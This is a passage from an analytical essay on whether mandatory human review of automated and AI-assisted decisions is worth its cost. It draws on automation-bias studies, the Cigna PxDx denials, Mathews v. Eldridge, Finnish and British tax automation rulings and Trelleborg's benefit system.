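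Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, which gave one group sound advice and the other group advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors. About 70% consulted it, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower, NEJM Clinician reported. Because both groups had AI, the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without any advice.

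Professional experience may help more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, those with more training were much less likely to be misled by wrong estimates of breast-cancer risk. This result is tentative because the sample was small and the trainees read descriptions of scans, not the scans themselves.

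Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most had not told participants how their decisions turned out. People and AI together tended to do better in the studies that gave this feedback. Explanations from the AI went with better results when people got feedback and worse results when they did not, as is the case for an official who approves claims but never hears about the bad ones.

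The effort an override takes also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. An office that lets officials approve with one click but requires a written explanation for every override therefore encourages them to let errors pass. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier research disagrees about whether it makes people defer to software more.

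Not every recent study found deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot prepared an assessment before the patient saw a specialist. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians with and without this help. This is evidence that physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot, but the notes would also be similar if physicians had ignored it. The similarity also doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors physicians caught.

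Newer models are better than the ones used in these trials. Better models make fewer errors, so reviewers have fewer to catch and more correct decisions they could wrongly change. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. An agency would need to test its own reviewers on its current software to know whether they still help.

### The 1.2-second denials

Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how this worked at Cigna, a large American health insurer. According to internal documents and former staff, software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for a given test. If it was not, a doctor signed the refusal, often in a batch, without opening the patient's file.

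The documents showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. At ten minutes a claim, the work would have taken 50,000 hours. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described the process, PxDx, as simple matching of codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the process took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. It also said that most patients paid nothing extra after a refusal, and that these refusals made up less than 1% of all its claims. It did not give an alternative figure for the time its doctors spent.

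Patients sued in July 2023, and their complaint repeats the 1.2-second figure as an allegation. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) allowed part of the case to continue. At that stage a judge generally assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the order did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The court did look at evidence on one question, and found that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx.

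The judge also considered health plans that promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna argued that its process complied because its doctors used the software. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling addressed what the plan means and whether the case could proceed, and was not a verdict against Cigna. Cigna (2025) then formally denied the allegations. Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed finishing the arguments over whether the case can be a class action in March 2027.

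If the former staff are right, these doctors saw nothing that could have revealed an error, so they could only approve the software's wrong refusals along with its correct ones. Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, but at least one PxDx refusal from early 2022 was. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and decided that the test had been necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal, so a small number of appeals would not show that the refusals were correct.

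The investigation also suggests that the cost of review can protect people. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for refusing a claim, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay many small claims than to contest them. Requiring review only for refusals can therefore discourage an insurer from refusing small claims, but not if a doctor can sign 50 refusals at once.

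### Benefits that error counts omit

A reviewer may learn something not in the file. The hotline workers could hear a caller's account, and the official in the housing office learned from the landlord that the rent had gone up. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that it matters whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision, not just whether a professional uses good judgment. A reviewer who reads the same record as the software and contacts nobody gives that person no chance to do so.

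This benefit doesn't require review of every case. A tenant who receives the full award has little to add, while one who faces a refusal may be able to explain a missing payslip in two minutes. Holding hearings only when tenants ask for them would cost the office even less, but Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask, and that those who do ask have already been harmed. An office could instead contact everyone it intends to refuse before the refusal takes effect, so that the cost would depend on the number of refusals rather than claims.

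Another benefit is having an official who can answer for the decision. Requiring a signature on every file may put that responsibility on the wrong person. Green argues that human oversight rules shift blame from the agency leaders who chose and designed the system to frontline staff with little power over it. An official who must approve hundreds of files a week can't explain or change the weight the software gives to income. A senior official with authority over the system could answer for its design without reading each claim, and a caseworker could explain and reconsider a refusal when someone complained.

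Some people will still think that nobody should be refused help unless a human has considered their case. That is a reason to review every refusal, even if the reviewer makes no fewer errors than the software, but a much weaker reason to review awards. Signing a decision after 1.2 seconds wouldn't count as considering the case.

Reviewers may also discover a fault that affects many cases. One such discovery could be worth more than years of individual corrections, given how many people Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused of owing money. But reviewers can correct cases without finding the cause. The Allegheny workers made up for many of the wrong scores, but De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report that the workers noticed the fault behind them. The software showed the workers a score without the inputs. The researchers thought that seeing the inputs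 might have exposed the problem, or might have made workers less inclined to look at the original records.

A fault can also affect too few of each reviewer's cases for any one of them to recognise it. If it affects one claim in 200 and 50 officials share 10,000 claims a week, each will see about one affected claim a week, which looks like an isolated slip. Somebody has to collect the overrides and look for a pattern. A specialist who recognised 60% of affected claims would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of about 1,000, a tenth of the week's claims. But most affected claimants would get no protection until the specialist had found the fault and the agency had fixed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about all oversight of aggregate performance, which can cover a very large number of decisions but detects harm to individuals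 late. Where that harm is an eviction or a child's removal from home, reviewing each such decision may still be justified if the reviewer has the records and the time to find the error.

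## Weighing a review against the delay it causes

Correcting a £2,000 mistake probably justifies a wait of several days. But nobody knows in advance which claims contain such a mistake, so other claimants wait too, and most of them already had the right decision. Review is therefore worthwhile only if, on average, the benefit of correcting errors outweighs the errors reviewers introduce, the time they spend and the delay to claimants.

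### The terms of the calculation

For a single case, review pays if

chance of a machine error × share of errors corrected × cost of an error

is greater than

(1 − chance of a machine error) × share of correct decisions spoiled × cost of an error + labour + this person's delay cost + delay cost to others

The last term is the delay that a review passes on to later cases.

Suppose a wrong decision on a housing claim costs either the tenant or the public £2,000. Officials correct half of the software's errors but wrongly change 1% of its correct decisions. Each review costs £5 in an official's time. The wait costs the claimant £5 on average and the others in the queue £2. The claimant's average would be £5 if, for example, one in six paid a £30 late fee like our tenant's.

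If the software has a 5% chance of being wrong about a claim, reviewing the claim prevents an expected loss of £50. Review also introduces errors with an expected cost of £19 and costs £12 in labour and delay, so the net gain is £19. At this error rate, forty claimants wait for each error an official corrects. If the chance of error is 2%, review loses about £12 a claim. It breaks even at about 3.1%.

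| Assumptions | Chance of machine error above which review pays |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.1% |
| Hurried officials correct one error in five | 7.6% |
| Both delay costs are ten times higher | 9.3% |
| Both of these changes together | 22.6% |
| Labour and delay cost nothing | 2.0% |

The second row leaves out the time that hurried officials would presumably save. But even if haste halved the cost of labour and delay, the break-even point would fall only to 6.2%. In this example, an office that skims files to shorten its queue loses more than it gains.

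Delay costs ten times higher are quite possible in a busy office. By the queueing formula given earlier, a ten-minute review causes about 20 times as much total delay to other cases when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time as when they are busy 80% of the time. If that raised the delay cost from £2 to £41 and nothing else changed, the break-even point would be about 7%.

The last row is a floor for the break-even point, because it is the earlier test of whether review removes more errors than it introduces. Higher stakes don't lower this floor, since a decision that review spoils costs as much as one it corrects saves. Even with £20,000 at stake on each claim, the break-even point is 2.1%. It falls further only if the officials' mistakes are less serious than the ones they correct. If they correct wrongful refusals that cost £2,000 and their own mistakes are £200 overpayments, the break-even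 point drops to 1.4%.

An office that can't put a price on delay can instead calculate how much delay could cost before review stops being worthwhile. Singh and colleagues calculate the highest review cost at which sending cases to a person is worthwhile by dividing the saving in error costs by the share of cases sent. Their formula assumes that the expert is always right. With an allowance for spoiled decisions, the limit in the housing example is £31 a claim at a 5% chance of error. Labour costs £5, so the waiting could cost up to £26. A manager who doesn't know whether a wait costs the average claimant £5 or £10 may still be confident that it costs less than £26.

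### Ranking cases when reviewers are scarce

An average error rate of 5% can hide large differences between claims. Suppose that of 10,000 claims a week, 9,000 have a 1% chance of error and 1,000 have a 41% chance. Reviewing all of them gains £190,000 a week. Reviewing only the 1,000 high-risk claims gains about £386,000, because each of the other reviews costs £21.80 more than it saves. A mandate that covers every claim can pass a cost-benefit test overall even though most of the reviews cost more than they save.

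An office may not have enough reviewers even for the risky claims. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, give the rule for a fixed number of reviews. The office should review cases in order of expected saving, starting with the largest, so that each extra review is worth less than the one before. It should stop when it runs out of reviews or the expected saving reaches zero.

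The expected saving depends on the amount at stake as well as the chance of error. In the housing figures, a claim with a 5% chance of error and £2,000 at stake has an expected saving of £19. A claim with a 20% chance of error and £200 at stake has an expected saving of £6.40, so it should be reviewed second, even though the software is four times as likely to be wrong.

Yu and colleagues assume that the saving from one review doesn't depend on which other cases are reviewed. That is reasonable for errors and labour but not for delay, because each additional review makes the queue longer for everyone. Their rule also counts reviews rather than hours. If some files take an hour and others five minutes, the office should rank them by saving per minute of review.

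One test of the approach used software that predicts when the Columbia River will be dangerously warm for salmon. In the test's illustrative costs, missing a warm day is as bad as paying for 100 reviews, and a false alarm is as bad as paying for three. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of safe water is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of warm water is worth reviewing only when that chance is above 33%. A benefit office could set different review thresholds for refusals and awards in the same way.

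The results also show that such low thresholds are hard to apply. Yu and colleagues built an estimator from six kinds of warning sign, and it ranked likely errors slightly better than the software's own confidence did. Its overall burden was still higher, equivalent to 0.57 reviews a day against 0.42, because it referred 44% of days to people instead of 31%. The break-even point in the housing example is 3.1%, and an office that can't tell a 2% risk from a 4% risk can apply it only to broad groups of claims.

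### Mathews v. Eldridge

The U.S. Supreme Court set out a constitutional test with similar terms in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it had tentatively concluded that his disability had ended. He disagreed in writing, but his benefits stopped after July.

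Eldridge could have asked for reconsideration and then a hearing. Instead he sued, arguing that the hearing had to come before the payments stopped. The Court had given welfare recipients that right in *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970.

The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards
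- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguards would require

These roughly match the harm from an error, the chance of an error and the reviewer's effect on that chance, and the cost of labour. The Court decided by six votes to two that Eldridge had no right to a prior hearing. Most disability cases depended on written medical reports, so a hearing would add little. The Court also thought that disabled workers generally needed the money less urgently than welfare recipients, although half of disabled workers' families had no more than $940 in cash and investments in 1965.

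The parties disagreed widely about the chance of error. Among people who appealed after reconsideration, 58.6% won. As a share of all denials, the reversal rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% excluding reversals at the quicker reconsideration stage. The Court gave these figures limited weight because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal didn't necessarily mean the original decision was wrong on the evidence then available. Unchallenged denials also count as correct in the two lower rates.

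Eldridge wanted the decision to wait because his payments would have continued until the hearing, and the government would have borne the cost of paying people who turned out to be ineligible. Our tenant is waiting for a first award, so there are no payments to continue. A rule that requires review before a benefit stops can therefore protect claimants from the effects of delay, but the same rule applied before a benefit starts leaves them without it while they wait.

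The Court also warned that the cost of protecting people who probably don't qualify "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving", because welfare budgets are limited. It didn't estimate how much deserving recipients would lose, and they need not lose anything if the legislature funds the hearings separately. The effect is more direct in a review queue, because an official who spends an hour on a hopeless claim can't spend that hour on the next one, whatever the benefits budget. The £2 in the housing example represents this loss.

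Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called the majority's view that claimants would suffer only a limited loss "speculative". He noted that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were sleeping in one bed. A claimant who won would get all the missed payments, but back pay doesn't reverse a foreclosure. When the majority let the case proceed before Eldridge had used up his appeals, it had itself accepted that he had at least an arguable claim to harm that back pay could not repair. An agency that counts only the unpaid benefit as the harm from a wrongful refusal will therefore sometimes greatly underestimate that harm.

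The test sets the constitutional minimum, so a legislature may provide more. The Court also said financial cost alone does not control the outcome. It judged procedures by how they work in "the generality of cases", which suits a rule that must apply to everyone but does little for a family in the Eldridges' position.

### What governments have priced

Official estimates of review duties have covered much less than the formula does. Under earlier British law, police had to tell people when software alone made a decision with an adverse legal effect on them, so that they could ask a human to reconsider it. This could alert a suspect whom software had matched to a watchlist. If an officer checked the match first, police didn't have to tell the suspect, but the check might take too long for them to act in time. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets police act first and have a person review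 the decision soon afterwards when telling the suspect would, for example, obstruct an investigation.

The Home Office estimated the cost of these reviews for the government's impact assessment, *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It started with a central estimate of 300 cases a year for London's Metropolitan Police, tripled it to cover the whole country, and assumed that police would use the new review in 90% of them. The resulting 810 reviews, at 15 minutes each and £20.66 an hour, would cost about £4,200 a year, or £36,000 over ten years. The ten-year estimates range from £500 to £177,800.

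Each review costs £5.17 in labour, close to the £5 in the housing example, and the total is small because there are few cases. The ICO's law enforcement guidance, *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, also describes solely automated adverse decisions as rare in this field.

The Home Office did not assign a monetary value to wrongful matches, whether reviewers catch them or miss them, or to the time between a match and its review. It reasoned that police would use the power only if they expected the benefits to at least equal the costs. But police budgets don't include the harm to an innocent person whom police stop because of a false match.

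Another estimate in the same assessment shows how expensive a brief human task can become at high volume. The Act ends a duty on police to record a reason each time they consult or disclose personal data in an automated system. The Home Office assumed 67 million uses a year at 80 seconds each, and valued the time saved at £42.8 million a year. This time it did consider what the step achieved, and thought the record had little value because an officer misusing a database would be unlikely to enter the real reason.

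The department counted the benefit of the Act's AI reforms to businesses almost entirely as savings on legal advice. It estimated that 13% of the 835,000 businesses that use AI with personal data found the ICO's guidance unclear, and that clearer law would cut their combined legal bill of £139 million by 5%, or £6.9 million a year. The department assumed the 5% figure and acknowledged that it had little evidence for it. The calculation leaves out the wages of reviewers firms no longer need, the value of quicker answers to customers, and the harm from errors that a reviewer would have caught.

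The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of its guidance on the new law, also puts a monetary value on few effects. Reading the guidance would cost each organisation £111, or about £4.9 million if all 44,000 businesses that use automated decisions read it once. The ICO listed answering people's requests as a cost and preventing discrimination as a benefit, but lacked the evidence to estimate the value of either. It counted £4.7 million a year in legal savings as a benefit, although a footnote attributes them to the Act rather than the guidance.

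The ICO also had no reliable count of the people affected, partly because the government's public register of algorithms usually omits the number of cases each system handles. Without that number, an outsider can't estimate the reviewers' workload or the number of errors. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, so better figures should now be possible. The department has promised to review the policy within five years.

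In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that California's draft privacy rules, which impose different duties, would cost $3.5 billion in the first year. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024), the rules cover cybersecurity audits, risk assessments, and consumers' rights to opt out of automated decision technology and to get information about its use. Notices and opt-outs concerning automated decisions made up $0.8 billion of the estimate, according to a breakdown by Capitol Matrix Consulting (2024).

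According to the breakdown, these figures cover only wages and payments to contractors, for tasks such as programming websites. They leave out how consumers and businesses would respond. That is a large omission here, because a customer who opts out may need a person to decide instead. A firm with many such customers could hire staff, let them wait or give up on automation, and each choice has a cost that the $0.8 billion excludes.

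Capitol Matrix thought the official figure was far too low, partly because the state had undercounted the affected businesses. Its client was the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wanted more time to comply. CalChamber (2025) cited the report as evidence that the agency had also overestimated the savings. The client's interest is a reason to be cautious about the size of the claimed shortfall, but an estimate limited to wages and contractors does leave out the cost of slower decisions.

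The final rules differ from those that Behnke and colleagues assessed. The agency narrowed its definition of automated decision technology in May 2025, and Consumer Reports (2025) objected that this left many Californians unprotected. A business can avoid offering an opt-out from significant decisions if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer, as *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations to Reign In AI* explains. The cost of review for a business that chooses this option will depend on how many customers appeal. Compliance begins on 1 January 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*.

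### Objections to the calculation

Critics of cost-benefit analysis worry that officials will count staff hours, which can be priced from wages, and leave out harms such as a false accusation or a lost home, which have no obvious price. The British and Californian estimates partly support this concern. But the officials also left out most of the cost of delay, so not all of the omissions favour scrapping review.

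One answer is to calculate how large the unpriced harm would have to be to justify review. If review costs £12 in labour and delay and the machine has a 5% chance of error, review is worthwhile when a wrong decision costs more than about £770. At a 2.5% chance of error, the threshold rises to about £4,400. A wrongful eviction probably costs more than either amount, but a single missed payment of £90 falls below both unless it leads to something worse. At 1%, if the officials' own mistakes are equally serious, review isn't worthwhile however much a wrong decision costs, and it could be justified on these grounds only by making the reviewers more accurate.

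Others object that some rights should not be traded against speed at all. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* argues that people need to know when software is making a significant decision about them and why, and to be able to challenge it or ask for a human to decide. A person who has lost that protection may reasonably feel that a quick answer doesn't make up for losing it. But this is a right to review on request, so it doesn't require people who don't ask for a review to wait.

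A legislature may still conclude that certain decisions always need a person, even when review costs more than it saves. The calculation then helps show how large a burden the right imposes and who bears it. In the housing example, reviewing a claim with a 1% chance of error costs £21.80 more than it saves. Taxpayers can bear more of that burden by funding extra officials, or claimants can bear it by waiting. Speed can also be part of the right, because a housing allowance fails in its purpose if it arrives after the eviction.

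An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. A £5 average delay cost might mean that five claimants lose nothing and a sixth loses £30 that they needed for food. Economists sometimes give more weight to poor people's losses for this reason. Suppose a legislature counts each pound that a claimant loses as three. If the software's errors hurt claimants, the £2,000 becomes £6,000, but the £7 of delay also becomes £21, and the break-even point falls only from 3.1% to 2.8%. If the errors are overpayments, which cost taxpayers, only the delay is tripled and the break-even point rises to 4.5%. Giving more weight to poor claimants' losses therefore doesn't always favour review, because they are usually the people who have to wait for it.

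A more serious problem for the calculation is that many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. An agency that estimates its error rate from successful appeals will therefore underestimate the chance of error and conclude too easily that review is unnecessary. It needs to investigate a sample of unchallenged decisions.

The formula treats each case separately, but machine errors can also arrive in batches. Suppose software gets 1% of claims wrong in most weeks, but one week in fifty a faulty update makes it get half of them wrong. In that week, 5,000 of 10,000 claimants get a wrong decision, at a cost of £10 million, and their appeals could keep a tribunal busy for months. Reviewing every claim still looks wasteful if judged by the long-run error rate, which is only about 2%.

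This is a strong argument for having people check some claims every week, but a weaker one for checking every claim. If officials check 100 claims and notice half of the errors, they will find about 25 errors in the bad week and usually none or one in a normal week. The office could do this before releasing any payments. If 50 officials shared the work and each claim took ten minutes, the check would delay every payment by 20 minutes.

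Software that selects cases for human review can end up selecting all of them. When Yu and colleagues moved their river model to ten new locations, a detector for unfamiliar data flagged every case, so a person had to review them all. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten locations, but that result assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and are always available. Neither assumption would hold in a benefit office that suddenly sent every claim to its officials.

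The last objection is that the formula compares reviewed software with unreviewed software, when the realistic alternative may be no automation. In the housing example, software that is wrong 5% of the time has an expected error cost of £100 a claim without review. With review, the total cost is £81, including labour and delay. Suppose that officials working from scratch would need £36 of labour and delay a claim. Their total would be £156 if they got 6% of claims wrong, much worse than reviewed software, but £76 if they got only 2% wrong, in which case the office would do best not to automate.

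In other cases the alternative is that nobody makes the decision. The Home Office noted that police had sometimes decided against using automated systems because they would have had to notify the people affected. If a force adopts such a system because of the new rule, none of the system's matches would have happened otherwise. The rule's effects then include both catching suspects whom the police would have missed and wrongly matching innocent people. The £4,200 a year includes neither effect, because it covers only the time officers spend checking.

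## Tax assessments and benefit claims that need an official

Few tax offices could go back to deciding every case by hand. Finland's tax office had automated many of its decisions by the late 2010s, although Finnish law still assumed that officials made them. Taxpayers complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who checks whether public bodies follow the law, and the Ombudsman ruled that these automated decisions lacked a proper legal basis.

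### The Finnish complaints and the law of 2023

Suksi's *Lagbundenhetskravet vid automatiserat beslutsfattande i myndighetsverksamhet enligt finsk rätt* describes two of the complaints. In the first, a tax return contradicted itself about the type of tax. After several automatic requests for an explanation failed to clear this up, the system issued a tax decision with a 20% surcharge and a penalty for lateness. The taxpayer had already paid the tax, but the office cancelled the decision only after the taxpayer objected. In the second, the system sent baseless letters to 11,000 farmers and other primary producers, threatening them with estimated tax bills and surcharges. The tax office said that none of them had to pay anything as a result.

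Each year the office used these procedures to send about 300,000 reminders about missing returns and issue more than 112,000 tax decisions based on estimates, with a surcharge of 25% of the estimated tax. A case could go from the first letter through the decision to collection without human involvement.

Deputy Ombudsman Maija Sakslin ruled in November 2019 that automated tax decisions did not meet the requirements of the Finnish constitution. Tax law allowed automation in investigating a case, but did not authorise software to decide it. Sakslin also found that taxpayers who telephoned reached staff who had not worked on their case, and that the tax office might not properly examine people's replies to automatic letters. In a related complaint, the decision did not show whether anyone had considered the taxpayer's arguments, and it named nobody to contact. Finland's Chancellor of Justice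 reached a similar conclusion in 2021 about benefit decisions at Kela, the social insurance institution, but did not suspect that Kela had failed to protect its customers' rights.

An official who read the first taxpayer's file would probably have noticed the earlier payment. An official might have stopped all 11,000 letters by checking only a few of them before the batch went out.

When the finance ministry consulted Sakslin (2022) on a draft law for tax and customs, Sakslin's *Lausunto* asked for precise legislation rather than a return to manual work. The new rules followed in 2023. According to the Finnish Tax Administration, its software follows precise rules set in advance and decides a case only if it requires no individual judgement. The Legal Register Centre, another Finnish agency, sends cases that don't meet the conditions for automation to a person, tells people when software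 has decided their case, and lets anyone who gets an automated refusal apply for a review (*Automated decision-making*). The law therefore requires an official for cases that need judgement, and offers review on request for many of the others.

A report for the Nordic Council of Ministers later suggested that neighbouring countries could learn from Finland's experience of regulating automated decisions. The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* describes a less favourable view from two Finnish researchers who read all the submissions on the general legislation. They thought the process mainly aimed to keep existing systems running, and found little sign of the citizen's point of view. Under the new rules, the people affected by mistakes usually have to report them, but someone who doesn't understand how the software reached a decision may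 not know there is a mistake to report.

### Two thousand staff-years and a queue of objections

The Finnish Tax Administration estimates that without automation it would need about 2,000 more staff-years each year, at a cost of at least €110 million. This estimate covers all of the agency's automation. It doesn't measure what mandatory review would cost, because an official who reviews a finished decision doesn't have to redo all the work behind it.

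If an official spent ten minutes on each of the 112,000 estimated assessments, the reviews would take about 18,700 hours a year. That is about 12 staff-years of 1,600 hours each, or about €640,000 at the agency's implied cost of €55,000 per staff-year. At half an hour per case, the reviews would take about 35 staff-years and cost about €1.9 million. Reviewing every tax decision in the country would cost far more, but the case for reviewing these assessments is stronger than for most decisions because they are adverse and carry a surcharge.

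Automation might also have moved human work to the objection stage. The agency received about 135,000 objections in 2022, down from 154,000 the year before. It cleared 179,000, including some that it removed as unnecessary. The share handled within six months rose from 22% to 50%. The Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *Press releases* already included one on long waits for these decisions in October 2021.

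The agency reports that the backlog fell by roughly 40%. Since it cleared 44,000 more objections than it received, the backlog must have fallen from about 110,000 to 66,000. At the 2022 clearance rate, that would cut the wait for a new objection from a little over seven months to about four and a half. The agency had temporarily added staff, but a drop in new objections also helped. If as many had arrived as in 2021, clearing the same number would have reduced the backlog by only 25,000.

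It is unclear how many of these objections automation caused. The agency doesn't separate objections to automated decisions from objections to officials' decisions, and it blames the slow handling on new off-the-shelf software and a change in how it schedules individual assessments. But even if automation had caused all 135,000 objections, officials would have had to spend almost 24 hours on each to cancel the saving of 2,000 staff-years.

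Automation almost certainly saved the agency work overall, and most people got a quick assessment. But taxpayers who received a wrong assessment could spend more than six months trying to correct it.

The agency also expects to use the 2023 law to automate some decisions on objections. That could shorten the queue if software grants objections that are clearly valid. Automated rejections would be harder to defend, because a taxpayer who objects to an automated assessment may want a person to read the case for the first time.

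### Whether a computer can fine a British taxpayer

British taxpayers also challenged automation, but in the tribunals, where the result depended on the wording of each tax power. HMRC, the British tax authority, penalised Khan Properties for filing a tax return on 16 May 2017 that had been due on 31 March. The company said its accountant was late because HMRC had suddenly withdrawn its corporation tax software, according to Ross Martin's *Computer not permitted to issue penalties*.

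Section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970 allows an authorised officer to set a penalty at the amount that "in his opinion" is correct or appropriate. Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017) reported that the First-tier Tribunal found a penalty HMRC had imposed under this power invalid because a computer had issued it. The tribunal decided that the section required a "flesh and blood human being" and that the notice should name the officer, so that the taxpayer would know where to send an appeal.

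The same problem arose in a 2018 case involving a company called Expion. The tribunal asked HMRC which officer had decided on the company's penalties. RPC's *Expion* recounts that HMRC replied that its computer systems had issued them automatically and that it could not name anyone. In its decision, published on BAILII, the tribunal held that the authorised officer had to be "a real officer" and not a computer.

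These rulings covered only penalties under section 100. HMRC mostly fines individuals for late returns under a newer law, which sets the amounts. The first penalty is £100, and daily penalties of £10 can follow once the return is three months late. But a taxpayer owes these only after ignoring a notice to file, and under the 1970 Act "an officer of the Board" gives that notice. In two appeals, by Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw, a First-tier judge raised this point unprompted and cancelled the penalties because HMRC had not shown that an officer gave the notices.

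The Upper Tribunal reversed both decisions in *HMRC v Rogers and Shaw* (2019). It held that a notice needs an officer's authority, but not an officer's name or signature. HMRC staff explained that a team of officers sets the criteria for who must file, and software searches the records for taxpayers who meet them. Officers check a sample of 200 cases, and a contractor posts the paper notices. The tribunal concluded that the officers had authorised every notice by choosing the criteria, so nobody had to consider Rogers or Shaw individually.

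The barrister Gordon (2020), in *An officer and an automaton*, pointed out that this still required human involvement at the start, and that other taxpayers could make HMRC prove it. Despite unease about computers issuing penalties without proper supervision, Gordon favoured changing the law to remove the difficulty, but only for future notices.

*Finance Act 2020, Section 103* (2020) lets HMRC do anything that an officer can do under tax law, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". Parliament also applied the section to past notices by treating it as always having been in force, except where a court or tribunal had ruled against HMRC on this point before 11 March 2020 and the ruling still stood.

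Peter Marano didn't file his 2012–13 tax return on time, and the penalties began at £100. In 2017 HMRC assessed tax of £5.7 million and added late-filing penalties of £574,422. Its evidence was mainly a microfiche record and a screenshot, and nobody explained what any officer had done. The Upper Tribunal would have allowed Marano's appeal under the test from *Rogers and Shaw*, but decided that section 103 had removed the need to prove an officer's involvement. The Court of Appeal agreed in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024). Gordon, who represented Marano, had argued that HMRC must still prove it.

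In a short remark about AI, Lady Justice Asplin wrote that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence", and noted that both sides accepted that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves. The court expressly left open whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement. The judgment therefore protects software that applies rules HMRC staff have chosen. HMRC would take a considerable legal risk by relying on section 103 to let an AI model decide whether a taxpayer's excuse was reasonable. But the remark wasn't needed to decide the appeal, and the court didn't define AI, so a later court could take a different view.

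An officer probably wouldn't catch many errors by checking each £100 penalty before it went out. The amount is fixed, and HMRC's records show whether a return has arrived. The harder question is whether the taxpayer has a reasonable excuse, and HMRC often learns about the excuse only after sending the penalty. Shaw had tried to file, but hadn't re-entered his login details at the last step, and HMRC's warnings went to his spam folder. Rogers seems to have thought that he no longer had to file. An officer who looked at the records beforehand would have seen only two missing returns. The Upper Tribunal rejected both excuses, although Gordon thought the tribunal had been too harsh.

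Waiting for an officer could even hurt some of these taxpayers. Someone who doesn't know that a return is missing may first find out from the £100 notice, and will owe more if it arrives after the daily penalties have started. But an officer could spend a day on a six-figure penalty at little cost compared with the sum at stake.

### Waiting times in benefit offices

Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, is often cited as proof that automation shortens the wait for benefits. It was the first Swedish municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, the last-resort payment for people who can't support themselves. The OECD's *New ways of providing social support through process automation*, which presents the municipality's own account, reports that the time to a decision fell from ten days to one.

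The dates don't support crediting software with those nine days. Trelleborg introduced online applications in 2015. By 2016, 75% of applications were made online and all of those got a decision within one working day, but the town took only its first step towards automation that year. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) reports that automated decisions became part of the process in early 2017. Officials were therefore already deciding online claims within a day, so removing them from some decisions could save at most one more day.

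Other changes probably explain most of the improvement. Trelleborg streamlined its procedure, stopped asking most applicants to prove their income and expenses, and checked about one application in ten. The online form also offered a next-day appointment with a caseworker. In the housing example at the start, six of the eleven days were spent waiting for the landlord to confirm the rent. An office that accepts the tenant's word can save those days without automation, but it runs a greater risk of paying the wrong amount. In 2019 Trelleborg went back to requiring some documents with new applications.

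The software still reduced the staff's workload. It handled about 30% of online applications entirely and helped with most of the rest. If three-quarters of all applications were online, it decided a little over a fifth of the total without an official. These were probably the easier cases, so deciding them automatically probably saved less than a fifth of the staff's time. Caseworkers still handled the complicated refusals and the appeals. Managers told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that refusals were much harder to program because there are so many possible reasons for them.

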